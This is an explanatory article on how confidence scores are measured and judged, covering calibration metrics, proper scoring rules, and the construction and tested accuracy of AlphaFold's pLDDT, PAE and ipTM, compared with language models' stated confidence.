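# Confidence scores in scientific models and in language models: how they are made, how accurate they are, and whether assistants could match AlphaFold

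## What is a confidence score, and what makes one good?

A confidence score is a number attached to all or part of a predictive system's output. It estimates how accurate that output is or how likely it is to be correct. A 70% chance of rain is a familiar example. Machine-learning systems now produce confidence scores for protein structures and for answers to everyday questions, and people use the scores to decide which outputs to rely on and which to check. Protein structure predictors and language models produce their scores in very different ways.

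AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Finding that structure by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. AlphaFold takes the sequence of residues and outputs coordinates for their atoms, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue, called the pLDDT. According to *pLDDT*, a guide from EMBL-EBI, which hosts the predictions, a score above 90 typically goes with an accurate backbone and accurate side chains, while a score above 70 usually means a correct backbone with some side chains out of place. Scores can vary widely along a single chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's results for nearly all human proteins, in which 58% of all residues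 scored above 70. AlphaFold outputs coordinates for low-scoring stretches too, so a biologist needs the score to know which parts of the structure to trust. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the public database, which now offers hundreds of millions of predictions and has a viewer that colours each structure by pLDDT.

A language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. A user can ask it how sure it is of an answer. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Their prompt requested a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 standing for a random guess among four options. The model generates that number, called its stated confidence, as text, just as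 it generates the letter. Researchers can also compute a confidence score from the probabilities that the model assigns to successive pieces of text, or infer one from hedging and refusals. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that these signals are not interchangeable and that users normally see only the text.

### Calibration and discrimination

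A confidence score can have good calibration, good discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely the scores match outcomes. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones.

Suppose two models answer 20 questions each, and each gets 14 right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% on ten answers, of which nine are right, and 50% on the other ten, of which five are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a user who has time to check only ten answers will find more errors with Model B. With Model A, the user can only pick answers at random and will catch three of the six errors on average. With Model B, the user can check the ten answers at 50% and catch five of the six.

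The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. For Model A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for chance. Model B's 14 correct and 6 incorrect answers make 84 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 of them, the two tie in 34, and the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in 5. Model B's AUROC is therefore (45 + 34/2)/84, or about 0.74.

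AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If Model B had given 9% and 5% instead of 90% and 50%, its AUROC would be the same, though its numbers would be absurd. A milder form of this problem occurs in practice. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, 270 questions and varied how much text it could generate before answering. With a few hundred tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.80, which made the scores useful for ranking answers. But the scores were still far too high. They averaged about 95% on correct answers and about 80% on wrong ones, or roughly 89% overall, while accuracy reached 63%.

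### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Each of Model A's 14 correct answers scores 0.3² = 0.09 and each of its 6 errors scores 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Model B's nine correct answers at 90% score 0.01 each, its one error at 90% scores 0.81, and each answer at 50% scores 0.25 whether right or wrong, for an average of 0.17.

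The difference between 0.21 and 0.17 comes entirely from discrimination. When 70% of answers are correct, a model whose confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones can score no better than 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model B splits its answers into groups whose accuracy is 0.2 above and 0.2 below the average, which lowers its score by 0.2² = 0.04. Any miscalibration would have raised the score.

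The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to grade forecasters at the US Weather Bureau in a way that gave them no reason to forecast anything but what they expected. His formula added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice today's scale. He also saw that forecasts could match observed frequencies without being useful. It also matters how often forecasters move towards 0% or 100%, and one who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day never does.

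Expected calibration error, or ECE, isolates calibration. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Models A and B both have an ECE of zero. Model A gives its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this alone can bring a model's ECE towards zero.

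The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which can hide miscalibration. Suppose Model C reverses Model B's confidence scores, giving 90% to ten answers of which five are right and 50% to ten of which nine are right. With ten bins of equal width, each group has a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.4. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

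| Model | Brier score | ECE, ten bins | ECE, one bin | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70% on all 20 answers (14 right) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% on ten (9 right), 50% on ten (5 right) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| C: 90% on ten (5 right), 50% on ten (9 right) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.26 |

Model C is an extreme case of a general result. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can only lower the apparent error, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a wide bin. But narrow bins each hold few answers, so their measured accuracy is mostly noise. Language models make this worse by repeating the same few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, on the same answers. Small differences in ECE between two papers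 mean little unless both used the same bins.

The Brier score needs no bins, but it is harder to compare between systems that grade their own answers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) notes that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, as when two weather forecasters predict the same rain. Language models that predict whether their own answers are right don't meet this condition, because the more accurate model has easier events to forecast. In the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a better Brier score than GPT-5 Standard (0.103 against 0.117) but a worse ECE (0.086 against 0.067). It also answered more questions correctly (83% against 77%), which may explain some of its lead on the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore best read alongside accuracy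 and AUROC.

### Why honest reporting gets the best Brier score

Let q be the probability that an answer is correct and r the confidence that the model reports. The answer costs (1 − r)² if it is correct and r² if it is wrong, so the expected cost is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The term (r − q)² is zero when r equals q and positive everywhere else, so the true probability is the single best report. If q is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

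A scoring formula is a proper scoring rule if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference, then at q = 0.7 an honest report receives an average penalty of 0.42 and a claim of certainty receives 0.30, so a forecaster should exaggerate. Developers can also build training rewards from proper scoring rules.

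A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report the probability its information supports, but the forecaster may have very little information. Model A's scores could correctly reflect the little information it has.

### A probability of being correct, and an expected degree of accuracy

AlphaFold's pLDDT is a prediction of another score, the lDDT, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the distances around a residue match those in the experimental structure. A pLDDT of 80 means that AlphaFold predicts an lDDT of 80. It does not mean that the residue has an 80% chance of being right, because the lDDT measures how close the match is and does not sort residues into right and wrong.

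If pLDDT is well calibrated, residues with a pLDDT of 80 should have an average lDDT of about 80. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared the two for 2.8 million residues in recent structures held out from training, and the straight line they fitted gives an lDDT of about 79 at a pLDDT of 80. AUROC and the ordinary Brier score need a yes-or-no outcome, so using them on a protein structure requires first choosing a cut-off for "good enough".

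AlphaFold's ipTM, a score for how well it has fitted several protein chains together, runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for a probability. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) compared ipTM with DockQ, a standard measure of how closely a predicted interface between chains matches the real one. On 62,681 predictions of antibodies bound to their targets, ipTM was excellent at distinguishing high-quality predictions (DockQ of at least 0.80) from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.93. But it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33 when treated as the probability that a prediction was high quality. ipTM could hardly be well calibrated for every DockQ cut-off, because fewer predictions pass a strict cut-off than a lenient one, and each prediction has only one ipTM.

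To fix this, the researchers used older structures to fit a curve for each cut-off that converts ipTM to the observed success rate, requiring only that the curve never slope downwards. On the newer structures, ECE fell to 0.013 and AUROC stayed at 0.93. ipTM already ranked the predictions well, and the labelled examples made it possible to convert its values into meaningful probabilities. The same method could not help Model A separate right answers from wrong ones, because Model A gives every answer 70% and a curve would convert all of them to the same new number.

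### Three tests of a confidence score

Good results on one set of test cases don't fully show how far a user can rely on a confidence score. That also depends on what the score's makers fitted it to, and whether it stays accurate on new kinds of input and when it is used as a target for optimisation.

AlphaFold's developers fitted pLDDT to errors measured against experimental structures. A language model can produce a percentage even if no one has ever compared its percentages with its mistakes. Even a properly fitted score applies only to the system whose errors were used to fit it. *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* (2026) describes a fix that made an antibody model's structures more accurate but barely changed its average pLDDT. The score still ranked residues sensibly, but its scale matched the noisier structures on which it had been trained.

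A calibration curve that fits one collection of data well can fail on new kinds of input. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted a curve on a general collection of protein complexes and applied it unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. At the medium-quality cut-off its ECE was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 of raw ipTM, although it still helped a great deal at the high-quality cut-off. AUROC hardly changed, so the ranking held up on the new collection even though the calibration did not. About 30 labelled complexes from that collection were enough to bring ECE below that of the raw score at the medium cut-off. An assistant faces this problem constantly, since its next question may come from any field. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

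Confidence is grounded if someone has fitted it to errors measured against an outside standard and tested it on cases not used in training. By that definition pLDDT is grounded, at least for proteins like those in its test set. The definition doesn't depend on how a score is expressed, so a percentage in a sentence could qualify even where a decimal from a specialised network fails.

Optimising for a confidence score can also make it misleading, even if the score is grounded. Every confidence score is too high for some outputs and too low for others. If someone generates thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, a disproportionate share of them will be overrated. Their scores will therefore tend to be too high, even if the score was perfectly calibrated across the whole batch. The same can happen during training, when a developer rewards a model for outputs that score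 well. In 1950, Brier had a similar worry about human forecasters, who might end up "playing the system" instead of forecasting the weather.

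## How does AlphaFold score its confidence in each part of a protein?

AlphaFold's developers needed a way to measure the error at a single residue before they could fit a confidence score to the model's errors. They chose the local distance difference test (lDDT), and pLDDT is a prediction of this measure.

### Measuring the error at one residue

One way to compare two structures is to overlay them as closely as possible and measure how far apart the matching atoms are. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, pointed out that movements of whole domains strongly affect such comparisons. A domain is a compact section of a protein that folds as a unit, and many proteins have several domains joined by flexible linkers. If a linker bends differently in the two structures, no single overlay fits both domains, and a domain whose shape was predicted correctly can look badly wrong. The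 lDDT avoids this problem by comparing distances between atoms in the experimental structure with the corresponding distances in the prediction, which requires no overlay.

AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version behind the public database, predicts an lDDT based on one atom per residue, the alpha carbon in the backbone. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* describes the calculation. A program finds every other alpha carbon within 15 ångströms (Å) of the residue's alpha carbon in the experimental structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The program then measures the same distances in the predicted structure and calculates the share that differ by less than 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The residue's lDDT is the average of those four shares, on a scale from 0 to 100.

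Suppose a residue has 20 such distances. In the prediction, 12 of them are within 0.5 Å of the experimental value, 16 are within 1 Å, 18 are within 2 Å and all 20 are within 4 Å. The shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, so the lDDT is

(60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5.

A distance that is off by 0.3 Å passes all four thresholds and gets full credit, while one that is off by 3 Å passes only the last and gets a quarter. A distance that is off by more than 4 Å gets no credit, however large the error.

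### The confidence head

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. From these, its network computes a list of numbers for each residue and another for each pair of residues. A final stage, the structure module, uses both to place the atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how a confidence head, a small network trained to predict the larger network's errors, produces the pLDDT at the end of this process.

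For each residue, the head takes in the list of numbers that the structure module holds after placing the atoms. The list has 384 numbers, according to Cazals and Sarti (2026), in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*. The head outputs 50 probabilities, one for each two-point range of lDDT from 0–2 to 98–100.

During training, the network predicts the structure of a protein whose true structure is known, and a program computes the lDDT of every residue. The head's loss for a residue, which training tries to reduce, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the head gave to the range containing the measured lDDT. The residue in the example above has an lDDT of 82.5, which falls in the range 82–84. The loss would be 1.39 if the head had given that range a probability of 25%, and 3.00 if it had given it 5%.

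This loss is the cross-entropy, and it is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Take a large group of residues that the head can't tell apart, and let *q*ₖ be the share of them whose lDDT falls in range *k*. If the head gives that range probability *p*ₖ, its average loss is

−Σ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

which is lowest when every *p*ₖ equals *q*ₖ. The head therefore does best by learning how often residues of each kind turn out to be accurate.

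The pLDDT is the expected score under these probabilities, calculated by multiplying the midpoint of each of the 50 ranges by that range's probability and adding the results. If the head assigns 20% to the range centred on 79, 50% to the one centred on 83 and 30% to the one centred on 87, the pLDDT is 83.4. The pLDDT doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. A residue gets a pLDDT of 70 whether all its probability is close to 70 or half is at 45 and half at 95.

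When AlphaFold 2 predicts a new protein's structure, the head computes the pLDDT from the same kind of input, without an experimental structure for comparison. The score can reflect an error only if the 384 numbers carry some trace of it. A shortage of related sequences is one plausible source of such traces. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the input contained fewer than about 30 of them, so the scores would be more accurate if the head could detect the shortage and lower them.

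The pLDDT head also seems to need much less training than the rest of the network. Evans, O'Neill and colleagues trained AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes of several chains, for two weeks before they switched on the head. The two remaining stages took a day each (*Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer*, 2021).

AlphaFold's developers divided the scale into four bands, which the database shows as colours. Residues scoring above 90 are dark blue ("very high"), those from 70 to 90 are light blue ("confident"), those from 50 to 70 are yellow ("low") and those below 50 are orange ("very low"). Cazals and Sarti report that in many well-studied organisms, 30% to 40% of residues fall in the two lower bands. According to EMBL-EBI, regions commonly score below 50 either because they have no fixed shape in nature or because they have one that AlphaFold 2 lacks the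 information to predict. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Why two domains can score high while their relative position is unknown

The lDDT is largely unaffected by domain movements, so the pLDDT gives little information about how domains are arranged. Suppose AlphaFold predicts the shape of two domains perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong by 30°. With one domain held fixed, a residue in the other that lies 40 Å from the hinge will be about 21 Å out of place. Its lDDT can still be 100 if every alpha carbon within 15 Å of it belongs to its own domain, because those atoms have moved with it. Only residues close to the other domain would score lower. AlphaFold could therefore correctly give both domains a pLDDT above 90 even if its prediction of the angle were no better than chance.

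The predicted aligned error, or PAE, covers this gap. EMBL-EBI's *PAE*, a guide to the score, defines it as the expected error in the position of residue X if the predicted and actual structures were aligned on residue Y. The alignment matches the position and orientation of Y's backbone, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of X's alpha carbon. AlphaFold 2 estimates a probability distribution for this error from the numbers it holds for each pair of residues, and the PAE is the mean of that distribution, in ångströms.

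A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 PAE values, which the database displays as a square plot with the residues along both axes. Dark green marks a low expected error and pale green a high one. Two well-predicted domains appear as two dark blocks on the diagonal. The areas off the diagonal show whether AlphaFold 2 has placed the domains reliably relative to each other. In the predicted structure of a human protein called mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1, the PAE between two domains is so high that EMBL-EBI calls their positions "essentially random", although the domains appear close together. Someone who looked only at the structure and its pLDDT colours could easily think they were in contact.

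### Scores for a whole structure: pTM and ipTM

Biologists often want a single score for a whole prediction, especially when choosing between several. AlphaFold's pTM is its prediction of the TM-score, an established measure of how well two complete structures match. The score runs from 0 to 1. Jumper and colleagues added pTM through further training after AlphaFold 2 had competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test of structure prediction.

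The pTM uses the same predicted distributions of error as the PAE. Let *e*ᵢⱼ be the error at residue *j* when the structures are aligned on residue *i*, and let *N* be the number of residues. Then

pTM = maxᵢ (1/*N*) Σⱼ E[ 1 / (1 + (*e*ᵢⱼ/*d*₀)²) ],

where E is the expected value and *d*₀ is a distance that grows with the size of the protein:

*d*₀ = 1.24 × ∛(max(*N*, 19) − 15) − 1.8.

Each residue contributes 1 if its error is zero, 0.5 if its error equals *d*₀, and close to 0 if its error is much larger. The formula averages these contributions for each possible *i* and takes the highest average.

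For a protein of 250 residues, *d*₀ is about 5.9 Å. Suppose it has two domains of 125 residues, each predicted almost perfectly, but with errors of about 20 Å between them. When the predicted and true structures are aligned on a residue in one domain, the residues in that domain contribute nearly 1 each and those in the other contribute about 0.08 each, so the pTM is about 0.54. A protein with an error of 5.4 Å at every residue would get the same pTM, but its PAE plot would look clearly different.

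The pTM can't be calculated from the PAE plot, because the PAE averages the possible errors, while the pTM averages their contributions to the score. An error equally likely to be 2 Å or 18 Å has the same PAE as one certain to be 10 Å, but when *d*₀ is 5.9 Å, the first contributes about 0.50 to the pTM and the second only about 0.26.

For complexes, Evans and colleagues created the interface pTM (ipTM) by changing the formula so that *i* and *j* must come from different chains and *d*₀ depends on the number of residues outside *i*'s chain. The ordinary pTM would still give two accurate chains in the wrong arrangement substantial credit for their individual shapes, whereas the ipTM scores only where the chains sit relative to each other. In one of their examples, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted an almost entirely wrong interface (a DockQ of 0.04 out of 1) for a complex of two chains with 628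 residues in total. The PAE was low within each chain and high between them, which correctly indicated that the arrangement was unreliable.

These scores also determine which structure a user sees. AlphaFold-Multimer runs five trained models on each complex and picks the prediction with the highest value of 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM. The pTM term gives some weight to the shapes of the individual chains.

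### AlphaFold 3: a generator and a separate head

AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes that can include DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. In training, the model learns to recover the true atomic coordinates after random noise has been added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps.

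This made the confidence head harder to train. AlphaFold 2 produced a complete structure every time it processed a training protein, so there was always an error to measure. A diffusion model performs only one denoising step at a time in training, so it has no finished structure to compare with the experiment. Abramson and colleagues therefore added a "mini-rollout" to training. They run the whole generation process, in larger steps than usual to save time, and train the head on the measured errors in the resulting structure. This means the head learns from structures made a little more crudely than the ones it will later score.

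The confidence loss doesn't affect how AlphaFold 3 generates structures. Training improves a network by following gradients, which show how a small change to each internal weight would change the loss. In Abramson and colleagues' diagram of the training set-up, the gradient stops before it passes from the confidence head back into the rest of the network. This prevents the network from lowering the confidence loss by producing structures whose errors are easier to predict instead of by predicting errors better. In AlphaFold 2, by contrast, the confidence loss was one of several auxiliary losses that Jumper and colleagues used to train the network alongside its main objective.

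AlphaFold 3's confidence head predicts a pLDDT for each atom rather than each residue, because small molecules have no residues. It also predicts the PAE and the error in the distance between each pair of positions. The distance error can be calculated without aligning the predicted and true structures.

Confidence scores matter more in AlphaFold 3 because it generates structures with a diffusion model. AlphaFold 2 tends to draw regions that have no fixed shape as long, loose ribbons, which a biologist can recognise by eye. A diffusion model produces sharp local detail even where it is very uncertain, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes shows compact structure in regions that have none. To discourage this, Abramson and colleagues added AlphaFold-Multimer predictions to the training data so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to produce similar ribbons. AlphaFold 3 still produces some false structure, but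 this usually has a very low pLDDT, which may be the only visible sign of the error.

### SimpleFold: adding a head to a finished model

SimpleFold, a protein structure model from Apple, completely separates predicting a structure from scoring confidence in it. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether structure prediction needs AlphaFold's specialised architecture. They built their model from standard transformer blocks, the components of most language models, and trained it without a pLDDT head to turn noise into structures, using a method closely related to diffusion.

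After training the model, Wang and colleagues froze its weights and trained a confidence module of four transformer layers. The frozen model generates a structure for a training protein, then processes that structure once more as if it were at the last step of generation. This produces a list of numbers for each residue, from which the module predicts the residue's lDDT. The 50 ranges and the cross-entropy loss come from AlphaFold 2.

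The frozen model can't have adapted to make its errors more predictable, so the module must learn to predict them from information already in the model. Researchers have also tried training confidence heads on the internal numbers of language models. But training SimpleFold's module requires a measured lDDT for every residue in the training structures, and most of what an assistant writes has no comparable measure of accuracy.

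### What made these scores possible

The measurements come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds about 230,000 experimental structures, by Cazals and Sarti's count. Each structure has a release date, so a model can be tested on structures released after the ones it was trained on. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released up to the end of April 2018 and tested its scores on 10,795 protein chains released after that. The scores only estimate how closely a prediction would match the kind of structure that researchers deposit in the archive, and a protein in a living cell may move between several shapes.

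Researchers had also agreed on ways to measure error before AlphaFold 2 existed. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* traces the lDDT to CASP9 in 2010. AlphaFold's developers therefore didn't have to invent their own measure, and couldn't be accused of choosing one to suit their model. The exact choice may not have mattered much, since *QMEANDisCo*, which describes another method for predicting the lDDT of each residue, notes that the measure agrees very closely with other local scores.

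Training the head is also easier because every protein chain divides into residues in the same way, so nobody has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, as they would with a paragraph of text. A prediction for a chain of 300 residues contains 300 positions to check, each by how well the distances around it match the experiment. One structure can thus supply hundreds of training examples, though they provide less information than the same number of independent examples because neighbouring residues tend to be right or wrong together.

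Finally, a computer can measure the errors without human judgement. According to *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*, this is why CAMEO, a project that continuously tests structure prediction servers, adopted the lDDT as its main score for single proteins. Automatic measurement is even more important for training the head than for benchmarking, because the network's predictions change throughout training and their errors have to be measured again. AlphaFold 2 went through about 10 million training samples in its first stage alone.

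## How accurate are AlphaFold's confidence scores?

On average, AlphaFold 2's pLDDT is close to residues' actual lDDT. But it predicts many residues much more or less accurately than their scores indicate, and some serious errors have very high confidence scores. The scores are also less informative about outcomes they weren't trained to predict, such as whether a newly designed protein will work in the laboratory.

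### The developers' test

The test by Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues covered 2,756,569 residues in 10,215 recent chains. The straight line that best fitted the results was

lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9,

which stays within two points of pLDDT over the whole scale. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that every residue fell exactly on the line.

A score can be nearly unbiased and still often be wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose half the residues with a pLDDT of 80 have an lDDT of 95 and the other half have an lDDT of 65. Their average is 80, so the score is well calibrated, but it is off by 15 points for every residue. A correlation of 0.73 between pLDDT and lDDT allows many such errors. The fitted line accounts for only 53% of the variation in lDDT (0.73 squared). Using it to estimate each residue's lDDT would give typical errors only about a third smaller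 than assigning every residue the average lDDT.

The researchers kept only one chain from each group of similar sequences, but they did not remove chains that resembled proteins in the training data, so the scores could be less accurate for unfamiliar proteins.

Errors on single residues partly cancel when a biologist averages pLDDT over a whole protein. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024), in *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, compared these averages with measured accuracy on targets from CASP15, the 2022 round of the blind test. The correlation was 0.97 for single chains but 0.67 for complexes of several chains. For pTM, the correlation on complexes was 0.70. Both scores were far too high for some of the poorer models of complexes, which users most need to catch. The gap for pLDDT may be partly because the measured score for complexes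 covered all atoms, while pLDDT covers only alpha carbons. But Edmunds and colleagues also cite another CASP15 group, which found the wrong domain orientation in up to a third of models with a pTM above 0.8.

### Comparison with crystal data

X-ray crystallography produces a map of electron density, and researchers build an atomic model to fit it. When AlphaFold disagrees with a model in the Protein Data Bank, the deposited model could be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this with 102 maps they computed without any information from the deposited models. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models. AlphaFold predictions had been used to help produce the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

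The researchers also overlaid predictions on the deposited models and measured how far each alpha carbon was from its deposited position. As a baseline, they compared pairs of crystal structures that contained the same components but packed differently.

| Structures compared | Median error (Å) | Share of errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
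| Prediction, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% |

Errors rise steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score is a useful guide to accuracy. The figures for the lower bands are less certain, because 86% of the residues scored above 90 and only 2% scored below 70.

The median error in the top band was 0.6 Å, but 1 in 10 atoms was more than 2 Å out of place. If errors with that median followed a bell curve in each direction, fewer than 1 atom in 100,000 would be that far out. Most very-high-confidence residues are therefore accurate, but a small group is badly wrong, and pLDDT alone doesn't identify it.

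pLDDT is not designed to predict some of these errors. The overlay covered the whole chain, so a domain with the right shape in the wrong position counted as an error. Terwilliger and colleagues separated out this effect by smoothly bending each prediction towards the deposited model. This reduced the median difference over a whole chain from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, while the same correction reduced it from 0.6 Å to 0.4 Å for the pairs of crystal structures. Much of AlphaFold's extra backbone error therefore came from distortion over long distances, which pLDDT largely does not measure.

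Side chains are another weak point. The researchers tested them separately by attaching AlphaFold's side chains to the deposited backbones. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed clearly from the deposited model, and 7% were also clearly incompatible with the density map. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Residues that matter for a protein's function were predicted no more accurately. Of the 733 that the original publications mentioned by name, 53 (7%) had side chains that didn't fit the map. AlphaFold 2's pLDDT predicts an lDDT based only on alpha carbons, so it can reflect side-chain errors only indirectly.

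Some mismatches between AlphaFold's predictions and experimental results may not be errors. Proteins move, and a crystal captures only some of their shapes. In one of Terwilliger and colleagues' examples, the density map was unclear where it disagreed with the prediction, which might have been a less common shape of the same protein. AlphaFold 2 also receives no information about ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape.

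The crystal pairs largely rule out movement as the full explanation, because AlphaFold's very-high-confidence predictions differed from experiment by about twice as much as a protein's shape typically varies between crystals. Ligands could still explain some of the difference, since both structures in a pair contain the same ones. Some confident "errors" may therefore be good predictions of the protein without its ligand, though these are of little use to a chemist who needs the shape of the binding site with a drug in it.

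Terwilliger and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with the developers' figures. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues had already reported that AlphaFold predicts the first rotation of a side chain correctly only about 80% of the time when pLDDT is above 90. The crystal data are therefore compatible with the developers' claim that pLDDT is well calibrated, but they show that "very high confidence" predictions are still less accurate than a good experiment.

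### What a low score means

A low pLDDT can be a sign of a failed prediction or of intrinsic disorder, meaning that part of the protein has no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested how well pLDDT detects disorder on 178,124 residues from CAID, a benchmark for disorder predictors. pLDDT's AUROC of 0.897 was competitive with the best specialised tools, though it was not trained for the task. Another part of AlphaFold 2, trained to predict whether a residue would be visible in an experimental structure, reached 0.921.

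Disorder could explain much of the 42% of human residues that score below 70, since an earlier study estimated that 37% to 50% of human residues are disordered. But some low-scoring regions take on a fixed shape when they bind to another protein. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that AlphaFold was much less accurate for chains that made a large share of their contacts with different proteins, which were missing from its input.

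The predicted coordinates can help to distinguish these cases. In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted low-scoring residues by how tightly they pack against the rest of the protein and how many rules of protein geometry they break. Many form wide, empty loops full of impossible angles, called "barbed wire", which have no value as a structure but are a good sign of disorder. Other residues pack tightly and look like ordinary folded protein. These are called "near-predictive" because some of them are almost correct. An intermediate category, "pseudostructure", resembles helices and strands but has few of the contacts that hold real ones together.

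Barbed wire is more common than near-predictive structure below a pLDDT of about 50, and less common above it. Pseudostructure occurs at every score from 20 to 70, so no cut-off removes it.

Experiments have confirmed only a few of the near-predictive regions. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. In one confirmed case, AlphaFold gave very low scores to most of one component of a large complex that helps cells start making proteins, yet its prediction closely matched the structure from electron microscopy. Near-predictive regions also overlap with regions known to fold only when they bind a partner. A low score may be reasonable there even though the predicted shape is right, because the protein has that shape only part of the time.

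### Confident errors

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), a philosophical study of how scientists make such models trustworthy, describes two safeguards against the false structure that AlphaFold 3 can produce in disordered regions. AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures, and its ranking formula favors those that leave more of the chain exposed, as it tends to be in real disordered regions. Its developers also checked, on proteins outside the training data, that low pLDDT identifies disordered regions.

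The second safeguard sometimes fails. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with DisProt, a database of disorder found by experiment, and classed 22% of residues as hallucinations. Some were disordered residues that AlphaFold 3 predicted with high confidence, even though they had no known tendency to fold. But the 22% also includes ordered residues predicted with low confidence, so it overstates how often AlphaFold 3 confidently predicts structure that doesn't exist.

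AlphaFold 2 has a similar problem with long helices. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, built a score based on how many neighbours each residue and those around it have. In 15.8% of 23,393 predictions of human proteins, at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by the new score. Most of these residues belonged to long, bent helices. The local geometry of such helices can be normal, which may be why their pLDDT stays high.

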